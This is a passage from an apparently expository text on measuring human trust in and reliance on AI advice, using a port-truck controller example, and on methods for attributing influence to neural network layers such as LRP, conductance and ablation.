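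The two forms aren't interchangeable. After the same account of bad performance, scores were 0.8 points higher on the long form than on the short form. One likely reason is that bad advice about phone plans makes an assistant useless but not deceptive, so ratings on the distrust items stay low, and reversing them raises the average. When the assistant hid its sponsors, which is deceptive, the gap was only 0.3. A researcher who gave the long form before a shift and the short form during it could mistake this gap for a change in trust.

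*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* recommends the short form for studies that follow trust over time in workplaces. Mira could fill it in between truck journeys, but not in the few seconds she has to accept or override a command, since reading even three statements would take her eyes off the truck. The short form also has no separate distrust score, so a low result could mean that she fears the controller or just that she doesn't know it yet. A sensible compromise is to use the short form during the shift and the long form once at the end, and never to compare scores between the two. Participants in the validation studies filled in the short form only once, after reading a scenario, so we don't yet know how it performs when a working operator answers it ten times a day.

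### The same word for different things

Researchers can use many other scales. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) identifies 30 scales, and many researchers write their own questions. The questions are also based on different definitions of trust.

*Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 journal articles, published before December 2023, that measured trust in AI with more than one question. Thirteen started from Roger Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust between people as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. In Lee and See's sequence from belief to behaviour, that willingness is closer to an intention than to an attitude. Another thirteen gave no clear definition, and three measured how trustworthy people thought the system was. Only one used the definition that Lee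 and See adopted, which treats trust as an attitude.

Aquilino and colleagues also sorted the questions into two types: cognitive trust, which concerns qualities such as competence and reliability, and affective trust, which concerns qualities such as care and benevolence. Nearly all the studies asked about cognitive trust, and twenty-four also asked about affective trust. A chatbot that became friendlier without becoming more accurate might therefore score higher on trust in some of these studies but not in others.

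The studies also differed in what participants had in mind when they answered. In fourteen studies they recalled a system they had used, in thirteen they did a short task with one, in nine they read a scenario, and in nine they thought about AI in general. The review did not cover conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work, so the real variety is probably greater. Two papers that both report higher trust after an explanation may therefore not have measured the same thing. The safest comparisons are between groups that answered identical questions in a single experiment.

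### Why a higher score doesn't mean better calibration

Neither validation of Jian's scale says whether 4.8 is a good score. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, tried to answer that question for another instrument, the Human-Computer Trust Scale, which has nine statements and scores from 1 to 5. They showed people short videos about facial recognition, used by the police in one study (711 people) and for payments in another (227). Participants filled in the scale and also chose one of seven descriptions of their trust, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". After merging descriptions whose scores didn't differ clearly, the researchers had four groups. They used the scores of the lowest and highest groups to set limits:

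- 2.30 or less: undertrust
- 2.31 to 3.60: adequate
- 3.61 or more: overtrust

These limits relate a score to how people describe their own trust. They can't show whether that trust is deserved, because nobody measured how well the facial recognition worked. The label "overtrust" rests on the assumption that complete trust is usually too much. The limit for overtrust is also rather low, since someone who gives the equivalent of 4 out of 5 throughout would count as overtrusting even if the system were almost perfect. Someone who scores 3.0 would count as adequately trusting even if the system were wrong half the time. Beltrão and colleagues warn that the ranges are only a starting point and that further research must check whether the "adequate" range is adequate.

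The same difficulty affects any experiment that reports only whether a display raised trust. Suppose three groups of port operators rate the controller on Jian's scale, once in dry weather and once in heavy rain. One group has no layer display and the other two have different designs. (The scores are invented.)

| Group | Dry, 99 of 100 right | Rain, 80 of 100 right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
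| Display X | 5.4 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Display Y | 5.4 | 4.0 | 4.7 |

Operators with X trust the controller more in all weather, but they distinguish good conditions from bad no better than before. Operators with Y have learned to trust it less when it performs worse, which is what a layer display is supposed to achieve. A researcher who looked only at the averages would miss this difference and conclude that X builds trust and Y does nothing. Detecting the difference requires a record of the controller's performance and trust ratings at two or more levels of performance.

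Even then, the table can't show whether 4.0 is the right score for a controller that gets 80 of 100 commands right, because no rule converts points on a seven-point scale into percentages. Kohn and colleagues describe a scale that avoids this problem by asking for percentages directly. Kristin Schaefer designed it for robots, and it asks people to estimate how much of the time a robot will meet certain criteria. If Mira estimates that the controller will steer correctly 95 per cent of the time in rain, the port can check its records and see that her estimate is 15 points too high. She could estimate the percentage exactly and still not know which commands to override, so researchers also have to look at her decisions.

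## Measuring reliance by comparing decisions before and after advice

To find out whether advice changed a decision, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without it. Most experiments on AI advice therefore have participants decide alone, see the AI's advice, and decide again. This two-stage design comes from research on how people take advice from one another. Psychologists call it the judge-advisor system because one party (the judge) makes the decision and the other (the advisor) can only recommend.

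Mira could take such a test in a simulator. The simulation pauses, she chooses "left" or "straight", and the screen shows the controller's choice. She can then keep her choice or change it. If she and the controller both chose "left" at first, her final "left" is no evidence that she relied on the controller. Schemmer and colleagues therefore look only at cases in which the person and the AI initially disagree.

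### Six measures from one test

In a hypothetical example, Mira makes 100 of these choices without a display of layer influence and another 100, equally hard, with one. In each set, her first choice matches the controller's in 70 cases (65 right and 5 wrong), and she sticks to it. In 20 cases her first choice is wrong and the controller's is right. In the other 10 her first choice is right and the controller's is wrong.

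She corrects 12 of her 20 mistakes without the display and 16 with it. In the 10 cases where the controller is wrong, she keeps her initial decision 4 times without the display and twice with it.

Researchers can describe her behaviour with six measures. Raees and Papangelis give formulas for the first four, and Schemmer and colleagues introduced the last two, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR).

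- Agreement fraction = final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions
- Switch fraction = decisions the person changes to match the advice ÷ all initial disagreements
- Over-reliance = right first decisions the person changes to wrong ones after the advice ÷ all initial disagreements
- Under-reliance = wrong final decisions despite right advice ÷ all initial disagreements
- RAIR = wrong first decisions the person corrects after right advice ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right
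- RSR = right first decisions the person keeps despite wrong advice ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

| Measure | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 88 ÷ 100 = 0.88 | 94 ÷ 100 = 0.94 |
| Switch fraction | 18 ÷ 30 = 0.60 | 24 ÷ 30 = 0.80 |
| Over-reliance | 6 ÷ 30 = 0.20 | 8 ÷ 30 = 0.27 |
| Under-reliance | 8 ÷ 30 = 0.27 | 4 ÷ 30 = 0.13 |
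| RAIR | 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6 | 16 ÷ 20 = 0.8 |
| RSR | 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4 | 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 |

The agreement fraction barely changes because the 70 cases of initial agreement outnumber the rest. The switch fraction changes a good deal but doesn't measure whether Mira was right to switch. Only the last four measures depend on who was right.

### More right answers, less resistance to wrong advice

Among the 30 disagreements, Mira's right answers rise from 16 to 18, but her resistance to wrong advice halves.

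RAIR is how often Mira switches when the advice is right, and 1 − RSR is how often she switches when it is wrong. Both are 60 per cent without the display and 80 per cent with it, so she has become readier to switch but no better at telling when she should. Her RAIR and RSR add up to 1 in both cases. The sum would be more than 1 if she could tell right advice from wrong, because she would then switch more often when the advice was right.

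Her score improved only because the controller was right in two thirds of the disagreements. On a stretch of quay she knows well, she might be right in 20 disagreements and the controller in 10. The same RAIR and RSR values would then give her 14 right answers without the display and 12 with it.

Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. The display leads Mira to reject right advice four fewer times but accept wrong advice two more times. This helps overall only if accepting a wrong command does less than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one. At a port, rejecting a right command may cause a minute's delay, while accepting a wrong one can cause a collision.

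Schemmer and colleagues call a person's reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Over all 100 cases, Mira scores 75 alone and the controller scores 85. Together they score 81 without the display and 83 with it, so she would do better to accept every command. To beat the controller, she has to recognise some of its errors. With an RAIR of 0.8 and an RSR of 0.6, for example, she would score 87.

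### Highlighted words in hotel reviews

Schemmer and colleagues tested their two measures on 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. Half the participants also saw the words coloured by how strongly each had influenced the AI's verdict. This is called a feature-based explanation, where a "feature" is any part of the input. The AI was normally right about 86 per cent of the time, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half its advice was wrong.

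| | Advice only | Advice with coloured words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The rise in RAIR was right at the usual threshold of statistical significance, and the small fall in RSR was well short of it. Trust hardly differed, so a questionnaire alone would not have detected the effect.

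The researchers conclude that the explanations did more than make people switch more often, since that would have lowered RSR as well. This argument is weak because the data are also compatible with a fall in RSR of about ten percentage points, as large as the rise in RAIR. The accuracy figures are better evidence. Switching at random would not have improved accuracy in this test, since half the advice was wrong. The advice raised accuracy by 2.5 points among people who saw coloured words and lowered it by 1.6 points among the others, a significant difference.

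People can also score a high RSR by resisting most advice, whether it is right or wrong. Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9 per cent as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but people who saw no explanations switched 29.6 per cent of the time when the advice was right and 28.1 per cent when it was wrong. With coloured words the rates were 38.9 per cent for right advice and 30.6 per cent for wrong advice, which suggests a slight ability to tell the two apart. People and AI together were not significantly more accurate than people alone, so the experiment did not meet the standard that Schemmer and colleagues had set.

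Each participant's RAIR and RSR rested on few cases. Eight reviews came with wrong advice, and a typical participant would have judged about four of them correctly before seeing the advice. A score based on four cases can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. Averages over a hundred people are still informative, but a port that wanted to assess Mira would need to test her on many more cases.

### Twenty-two studies and three vocabularies

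Raees and Papangelis chose their 22 studies from 729 search results in two databases. Twenty of the studies used novices, mostly crowd workers (people who do small online tasks for pay), and 20 used a decision process with at least two stages. Participants judged things like loan applications, bird photographs and film reviews, but none supervised a vehicle or an industrial process.

The studies differ in what they count. Raees and Papangelis distinguish three views. Ten studies took the traditional view, comparing the final decision with the advice and ignoring the first decision. Another ten took the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues. Two took the dominance view, proposed by Federico Cabitza and colleagues in 2023, which concerns whether the technology's influence over people was beneficial or detrimental. The table shows the label for the same behaviour under each view.

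| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | left out | detrimental reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | left out | beneficial under-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
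| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | left out | detrimental under-reliance |
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | left out | beneficial reliance |

In the fourth row, the dominance view uses "over-reliance" for a person who rightly takes the AI's advice. Even in its ordinary sense, over-reliance can be calculated in several ways that give different figures for the same person. Without the display, Mira gives up a right answer for a wrong one in 6 of 30 disagreements, or 20 per cent. Those 6 are 60 per cent of the 10 cases in which she was right at first and the controller was wrong. The traditional view also counts the 5 errors that she and the controller share, so she accepts 11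 of the controller's 15 wrong commands, or 73 per cent. Anyone comparing two experiments therefore has to check what each one divided by.

Raees and Papangelis list feature-based explanations in their table of interventions as having no effect on appropriate reliance. A display of layer influence would be similar, since it also divides an output among parts, although those parts are inside the network. But they cite only two studies for this finding, even though 11 of the 22 studies used feature-based explanations, including the hotel review experiment with its higher RAIR. This suggests that such explanations have no dependable effect.

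The interventions they list as helpful mostly make people think harder or give them another view. Examples are a second opinion and cognitive forcing, which makes people reason for themselves before they accept advice. One common form of cognitive forcing is to ask for the person's own answer first. A two-stage test also does this, so the test may itself reduce over-reliance. Mira might resist wrong commands fairly well in the simulator, where she has to commit to her own choice first, and do worse at work, where the controller's choice is on the screen from the start.

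### Telling people about a model's limits

Researchers can also ask people to rate each case instead of making a decision about it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) did this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), with 418 people in the UK who had no medical role. Participants saw images of skin lesions, some of which were melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each image came with a model's melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had most influenced the model. The reliability score compared how the network's successive layers responded to the image with how they had responded to similar images in training. It was low when the image was unlike anything in the training data.

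Before starting, participants received one of five introductions:

- no example predictions
- two examples in which the model was confident
- two examples in which it was unconfident
- one example of each kind
- one example of each kind, plus a warning that rotating, blurring or brightening an image slightly could change the prediction a great deal

Participants then rated 15 cases from 0 to 100 for trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy. The five sets of cases differed in how often the model was right. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between a participant's ratings and the model's actual performance, using six benchmarks. On one benchmark, if the model was right in 12 of 15 cases (80 per cent) and a participant's average trust was 70, the distance was 10 points.

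The introductions had little effect on scores on a general trust questionnaire once the researchers controlled for participants' existing characteristics, such as a tendency to trust machines. They had more effect on ratings of individual cases. People who had read the warning about the model's weakness gave an average trust rating of about 73, compared with 67 for people who had seen no examples, perhaps because candour makes a system seem more trustworthy. With the same controls, these two groups also differed in calibration on three of the six benchmarks for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy.

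This is weak support for disclosing limits. The group that saw the warning had also seen two examples, while the group it differed from had seen none. The fairest comparison is with people who saw the same kinds of example without the warning, and the researchers found no significant difference between those two groups.

The sets of cases seemed to matter far more, accounting for about 31 per cent of the variance in how well case-by-case trust was calibrated, while the introductions added 3 per cent. Ventura and colleagues infer that participants noticed how good the predictions were, but the gap between trust and accuracy can vary between sets even if nobody notices anything. If everyone rated every case at 70, people whose model was right 60 per cent of the time would be 10 points off, and people whose model was right 90 per cent of the time would be 20 points off. The set would then explain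 all the variation in calibration even though trust did not vary. In the trust ratings themselves, the sets accounted for only 6.4 per cent of the variance, which is a better guide to what people noticed.

Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either. This may be because participants never learned which of the model's lesion predictions were wrong. Operators in Lee and Moray's plant did get such feedback, since they could see a fault spoil their output.

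An average distance also fails to show whether people trust right commands more than wrong ones. Suppose the controller is right in eight of ten cases. Mira rates her trust at 80 every time. Tom gives 90 to the eight right commands and 40 to the two wrong ones, which also averages 80. Both have a distance of zero, but only Tom's ratings would help someone decide which commands to override. The skin-lesion participants made no such decisions, so the experiment measured how well their opinions fitted the model but did not measure their reliance on it.

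### Showing the parts behind a recommendation

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* measured people's decisions, but only after they had seen the AI's advice. The 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high, and they saw an AI system's overall verdict from the start. Half the participants also saw two component verdicts, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the technical details.

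This is closer to a layer display than coloured words are, because it shows some of what went into the overall answer. The results resemble Mira's.

| | Overall verdict only | With component verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 41.9% | 35.8% |

Both changes were statistically significant. Because the advice was right three times out of four, overall accuracy rose by 2.2 percentage points, but this increase was not significant. People followed right advice 11.7 points more often than wrong advice without the component verdicts and 10.5 points more often with them, so the verdicts did not help people tell right advice from wrong.

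Showing the two component verdicts changed decisions only when they agreed. People seem to have taken agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether its components agreed or not. A layer display could mislead an operator in the same way if several layers appeared to support a command but their agreement was unrelated to whether the command was right.

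Participants' first decisions weren't recorded, so we can't tell whether a given participant was persuaded or had thought the same all along, and we can't calculate RAIR or RSR. But the researchers assigned people to the displays at random, so the two groups should have held similar opinions beforehand, and comparing them can still show the display's effect. Researchers can use the same approach to study reliance in tasks where asking for a first decision would be impractical.

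### When the controller acts unless someone stops it

In many control jobs, the system keeps acting until an operator intervenes. An operator like Mira makes no decision before seeing the system's command, and often no visible one afterward, because she accepts the command by doing nothing. Researchers could pause a simulator every few seconds to ask what she would do, but that would remove the time pressure and remind her to pay attention.

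Alternatively, researchers can divide a drive into short stretches and establish for each whether the person supervising the truck needed to step in. A simulator can save the truck's state at the start of a stretch and run that stretch again without her. If the truck leaves its safe route, an intervention was necessary. Nobody can rerun a drive on a real quay, so experts would have to judge from recordings, with less certainty.

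As in the car experiment, there are four possible outcomes. Mira can intervene when she needs to, leave the controller alone when it is doing well, intervene needlessly (a false intervention), or fail to intervene in time (a missed intervention). Here is an invented result for 200 stretches, 20 of which required her to intervene.

| | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary interventions in time, out of 20 | 12 | 16 |
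| Missed interventions | 8 | 4 |
| False interventions, out of 180 | 18 | 54 |
| Stretches handled correctly, out of 200 | 174 | 142 |

Counting overrides would tell us only that Mira takes over more often, 70 times instead of 30. She handles fewer stretches correctly with the display, but it may still be worth having. It prevents four missed interventions and adds 36 false ones, or nine for each miss prevented. The port may readily accept that if a false intervention wastes twenty seconds and a missed one damages a truck. But if Mira is in charge of six trucks, each false intervention also takes her attention away from the other five.

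The car experiment had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong verdict was automatically right. Even so, participants overrode the AI in 30.5 per cent of cases and were wrong to do so about twice as often as they were right. A steering command has many alternatives, so Mira may correctly see that four degrees left is wrong and then steer ten degrees right into a stack of containers. Researchers therefore have to score both her decision to take over and what she does afterwards.

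Timing also matters, because an intervention a tenth of a second before a collision counts as "in time" but leaves no margin. It can be measured as the delay between when the danger first became visible and when Mira takes over. The average delay can mislead, however, because it leaves out the dangers where she never takes over. Suppose that in ten dangerous stretches she takes over five times without the display, after 2 seconds on average, and nine times with it, after 3 seconds on average. The longer average doesn't necessarily mean that the display slows her down, because it includes four dangers that she would otherwise have missed. It is safer to report how many of the ten dangers she had dealt with after 2 seconds, after 3 seconds, and so on.

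Finally, researchers need to know what Mira was watching. If she doesn't intervene, she may have judged the steering sound, or she may have been looking at another truck. Ventura and colleagues describe two kinds of error people make when they rely too heavily on automation. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, and an omission error is missing a critical event because the system did not flag it. A missed intervention can be either, and the remedies differ. A clearer display might help her catch a command that looks wrong on inspection, but not if she isn't looking at that truck.

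Eye tracking, or a record of which camera views and displays she opens, can help separate the two. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who said they relied more on the AI system also used its explanations more, though the correlation was only 0.26. People who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the system less. At the port, the layer display is the explanation and the camera picture is the evidence. An operator who spends more time on the display may spend less on the camera picture, and would then be less able to spot a fallen pallet.

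The stretches also depend on one another. If Mira takes over early, the truck may never reach the difficult corner where other operators go wrong. One group can face easier situations than another because of its own earlier choices. Starting every stretch from the same saved state solves this problem, but it also prevents trust and boredom from building up over a long shift. A thorough experiment would include both short, identical stretches and some long, uninterrupted drives.

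### Whether calibrated trust is the right goal

All these measures assume that someone can tell which commands were right. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that for many decisions nobody can. Their example is a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog with a storm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker follows the advice, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures their head. The recommendation was correct and the hiker's trust in it was justified, but this tells us little about whether the decision was good.

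Benk and Sokol borrow from decision theory the distinction between small-world problems, where the possible situations, options and consequences are known, and large-world problems, where some of them are not. In a large-world problem, the person may not even be sure what she wants. Calibrating trust requires a correct answer to compare the advice with, a standard that stays the same while the person uses the system, and a fixed set of options. Large-world problems may offer none of these. The hiker, for example, could also have waited, turned back or asked someone more experienced. In their view, a test that records only whether people accept or reject advice leaves out the hardest part of such decisions, working out what the problem is. They want researchers to study how people and AI systems can do this together.

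Benk and Sokol object to calibration as a goal for every kind of AI assistance, and the objection is a good one. They accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems. Keeping a truck on a known route is a much better-defined problem than choosing a path in fog, since the port can state in advance what counts as a safe command and check afterwards whether the truck stayed on its route.

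Even the hiker's case leaves more room for calibrated trust than they allow. Lee and See's idea of specificity applies because the tool deserved trust about distance but had not earned any about safety in a storm. A hiker whose trust was this specific would have taken the advice as an answer about distance and then asked about safety.

Ziyang Guo and colleagues offered another reply in 2024, based on decision theory. They proposed measuring reliance against the best decisions a rational person could make with the same information, given a stated value for each outcome. The port would have to put figures on delays, damage and injuries, and a command would no longer count as "right" merely because it kept to the route. Benk and Sokol answer that the method works only once the problem is already settled. That is a serious limitation in medicine or personal finance, but a port has to settle much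 of the problem anyway before it lets a driverless truck move.

Their argument does expose a gap in experiments on control. When the rain gets heavy, Mira's best choice may be to slow the truck down, stop it until visibility improves, or call a colleague, rather than accept the controller's command or steer herself. A study that allows only "accept" and "override" would either forbid these choices or count them all as overrides. Recording them separately would show whether a display of layer influence leads operators to slow down when the controller is performing poorly, which may be the display's most useful effect.

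## Calculating how much each layer influences a control decision

To display layer influence, engineers need a number for every layer, which they can calculate in several ways. They can trace the output backwards through the network, track how it builds up as the input changes, remove a layer and see how the output changes, or calculate how small disturbances travel through the network. These methods can give different answers about which layer matters more, even in a network small enough to check by hand.

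The network below turns two sensor readings, x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0.2, into a steering command. As in the earlier toy controller, max(0, …), called a ReLU, replaces a negative total with zero.

- Layer one: a1 = max(0, x1 + x2) = 0.6 and a2 = max(0, x1 − x2) = 0.2
- Layer two: b1 = max(0, a1 + 2 × a2) = 1.0 and b2 = max(0, a1 − a2) = 0.4
- Command: 0.4 × b1 + 0.25 × b2 = 0.5 degrees left

### Tracing the command backwards

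Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, divides the output among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's share among the units of the layer before, and so on back to the inputs. Engineers use it to find out how much of one particular output came through each unit. The basic rule is:

relevance of unit j = sum, over the units k in the next layer, of (input from j to k ÷ total input to k) × relevance of k

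Of the 0.5 degrees, b1 supplies 0.4 and b2 supplies 0.1. The input to b1 is 0.6 from a1 and 0.4 from a2, so its share splits into 0.24 and 0.16. The input to b2 is 0.6 from a1 and −0.2 from a2, which makes 0.4 in total, so its share splits into 0.15 and −0.05. The last figure is negative because a2 pulled b2 down. The same arithmetic, carried back to the sensor readings, gives this table:

| | First unit | Second unit | Total |
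|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Layer one | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Layer two | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) explains that in a simple ReLU network, the basic rule gives the same scores as multiplying each activation by its gradient (how much the output changes per small change in the activation). A small increase in a1 raises the command by 0.65 times as much, so the gradient is 0.65. Multiplying it by a1's activation of 0.6 gives a score of 0.39.

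LRP is a family of rules, each of which gives different scores for the same command. The z⁺ rule ignores negative inputs, so a1 gets all of b2's share and the layer-one scores become 0.34 and 0.16. The αβ rule weights positive inputs by α and negative ones by β, with α − β = 1. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes the γ rule, which gives positive weights extra importance.

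### Building the command up from a reference

Conductance starts from a reference input, the baseline, and moves in a straight line to the actual input. At every point on the way, it records how much of the change in the output passes through a given unit. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define it as:

conductance of y = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

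Here F is the network's output, x the actual input, x′ the baseline and α the fraction of the way from x′ to x. The result shows which units account for the difference between the command at x and the command at the baseline. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) later proved that the formula is equivalent to a simpler calculation on the hidden layer, which standard software can run.

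If the baseline is zero for both readings, the scores in the steering network equal the basic LRP scores. If the baseline is instead another moment on the road, with x1 = 0.2 and x2 = −0.2, when the command was 0.32 degrees, the conductances in each layer add up to the 0.18-degree difference between the two commands. In layer one they are 0.315 for a1 and −0.135 for a2, and in layer two they are 0.08 for b1 and 0.10 for b2.

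The score of a2 has changed sign. Its activation rises from 0 to 0.2 when we start from the zero baseline, which raises the command, but falls from 0.4 to 0.2 when we start from the other baseline, which lowers it. Both scores are correct because each measures a2's influence relative to a different baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, cites an experiment in which switching from a zero baseline to an average one reversed the sign of the scores for most input features.

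Conductance is more useful than gradients when an output reaches a limit. If the truck's software capped commands at 0.45 degrees, a small change in either reading would leave the command at the cap, so every gradient would be zero and every unit would appear to have no influence. Conductance from the zero baseline would still account for all 0.45 degrees, because it includes the part of the path before the command reaches the cap.

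### Why every layer gets the same total

In the examples so far, layers one and two always had equal totals. The same happens in any purely sequential network, where everything that reaches the output passes through every layer.

LRP divides unit k's relevance into fractions, each equal to one of the unit's inputs divided by the sum of all its inputs. These fractions add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same when stepping back one layer, and every layer has the same total as the output.

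Conductance uses the chain rule of calculus. At each small step along the path, the output can change only because units in layer one change, so multiplying each unit's change by its effect on the output and summing over the units gives the change in the output. The same is true of layer two. Adding up all the steps gives F(x) − F(x′) for any layer, a property Dhamdhere and colleagues call completeness.

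A display of these totals would show Mira the same thing for every command, in dry weather and in heavy rain, with layer one and layer two at 50 per cent each. With ten layers, each would always be at 10 per cent.

LRP is designed to conserve relevance, so every layer has the same total. *Towards Novel Insights in Lattice Field Theory with Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), which applies LRP to physics, points out that conservation keeps the explanations from different layers closely related and prevents relevance from appearing without a source. Because the totals are equal, the scores can be used to compare units within a layer but not to rank layers.

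The result depends on several conditions, one of which concerns biases, the constants that many networks add to a unit's total. If b1 had a constant of 0.25, its activation would be 1.25 and the command would be 0.6 degrees. The constant would supply a fifth of b1's input and 0.1 degrees of the command. According to *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), relevance assigned to a bias stays there because a bias has no connection to earlier layers. Layer two would therefore have a total of 0.6 and layer one a total of 0.5, only because the calculation counts the constant in layer two.

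Conservation also depends on ε, a small number that some versions of LRP add to the denominator to avoid dividing by nearly zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that conservation holds only if ε is small enough to neglect, because ε absorbs some relevance at every step. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) used 0.1, a relatively large value, to get smoother results. With that value at every step, the totals in the steering network would be 0.42 for layer two, 0.37 for layer one and 0.30 for the inputs. A viewer might conclude that later layers matter more, when the totals shrink only because of the relevance ε absorbs.

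Displays can also break the tie by adding up absolute values. With the baseline of 0.32 degrees, layer one's scores of 0.315 and −0.135 would add up to 0.45, and layer two's to 0.18. Layer one would look two and a half times as influential because its units partly cancel each other out, but that cancellation doesn't measure how much the layer affects the command.

### Taking a layer out

A more direct approach is to replace a layer's output with something else and run the rest of the network, which researchers call ablation:

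influence of a layer = original command − command with the layer's output replaced

A layer's influence can be measured by replacing its output and seeing how much the command changes. The replacement can be the layer's own input, which bypasses the layer. The original command is 0.50 degrees. If layer two receives x1 and x2 in place of a1 and a2, bypassing layer one, the command falls by 0.13 degrees to 0.37. If the output stage receives a1 and a2 in place of b1 and b2, bypassing layer two, the command falls by 0.21 degrees to 0.29, so layer two seems more influential.

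Other replacements rank the layers differently. Replacing either layer's activations with zeros reduces the command to 0, so both layers score 0.5. Researchers also use activations from a different input, a technique called resample ablation. If we replace layer one's activations with those from x1 = 0.2 and x2 = −0.2, the rest of the network computes the same output as it did for that input, and the command is 0.32. Replacing layer two's activations gives the same result, as would replacing any complete layer in a sequential network, so resampling also gives equal scores.

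Using an average over several inputs can give the layers different scores again. Suppose we average that same moment with another at which both readings were 0.2. The average layer-one activations are 0.2 and 0.2, which lead to a command of 0.24 degrees. The average layer-two activations are 0.6 and 0.2, which lead to 0.29 degrees. Layer one now scores 0.26 and layer two 0.21, which reverses the ranking from bypassing.

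| Method | Layer one | Layer two |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Conductance, zero baseline | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Conductance, other moment as baseline | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Replacement with zeros | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Replacement from the other moment | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Bypass | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Replacement with the two-moment average | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Bypassing has its own weakness in a sequential network, because the result depends on the order of the units in a layer, which is arbitrary. An engineer could swap b1 and b2, along with their weights, and the truck would drive exactly as before. But bypassing layer two would then put a1 in b2's place instead of b1's, and the command would be 0.23 degrees instead of 0.29. Bypassing is also impossible if a layer has more or fewer units than the one before it, as most do in many designs.

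The rest of the network may also respond abnormally to a replacement that did not occur in training. Layer two was trained on layer one's activations, not on raw sensor readings, so part of the 0.13 degrees may result from the unfamiliar kind of input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, discussed below, treats this as a question of whether the test is valid.

### A method from control engineering

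*From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) analyses a neural network with tools that control engineers use for machines. The two properties that matter are controllability, which is how easily the inputs can change an internal quantity, and observability, which is how strongly that quantity affects the output. The method has four steps.

1. Choose an input and replace the network near it with a linear approximation. A matrix B records how much each hidden unit changes per small change in each input, and a matrix C how much the output changes per small change in each hidden unit.
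2. Calculate W_C = BBᵀ for controllability and W_O = CᵀC for observability. The diagonal of each matrix gives one score per unit.
3. Find the eigenvectors of W_C × W_O. Each is a direction, meaning a fixed combination of units that move together. The square root of its eigenvalue, the Hankel singular value, is large if inputs easily excite the direction and the direction strongly affects the output.
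4. Score each unit by adding up, over all directions, the singular value (or a power of it) times the square of the unit's part in the direction.

The steering network has one output, so only one direction matters. Its singular value is 1.20, and the unit scores are 0.13 for a1, 0.10 for a2, 0.97 for b1 and 0.003 for b2. Layer two has 81 per cent of the total, so this method seems to rank the layers without a baseline or replacement.

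The ranking isn't reliable, however. Multiplying layer one's weights by ten and dividing layer two's by ten leaves every command unchanged, as in the earlier toy controller, but raises layer one's share from 19 to 96 per cent.

Observability is also a problem. Moon sets C to zero for all layers before the last hidden layer, because only that layer feeds the output directly. In one of his examples, a network with two hidden layers of two units each, the unit with the highest importance is in the first layer and has an observability of zero. Keeping the connections between layers in the linear model would correct this. In the steering network, a1 and a2 would then have observabilities of 0.42 and 0.30.

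Moon tried the method on two networks, with four and six hidden units, and calls it a starting point for others to refine. He also shows that the results depend on the input. The largest singular value was 0.198 at one input but 0.060 at another, where many units were close to inactive. The directions may help an engineer who already thinks in these terms see which combinations of units respond to a sensor, but the method's scores shouldn't be added up to rank layers.

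### Networks that keep a running total

Many modern networks, including the transformers behind chatbots, have skip connections. A layer with a skip connection adds its result to its input instead of replacing the input, so the network's output depends on the running total after the last layer.

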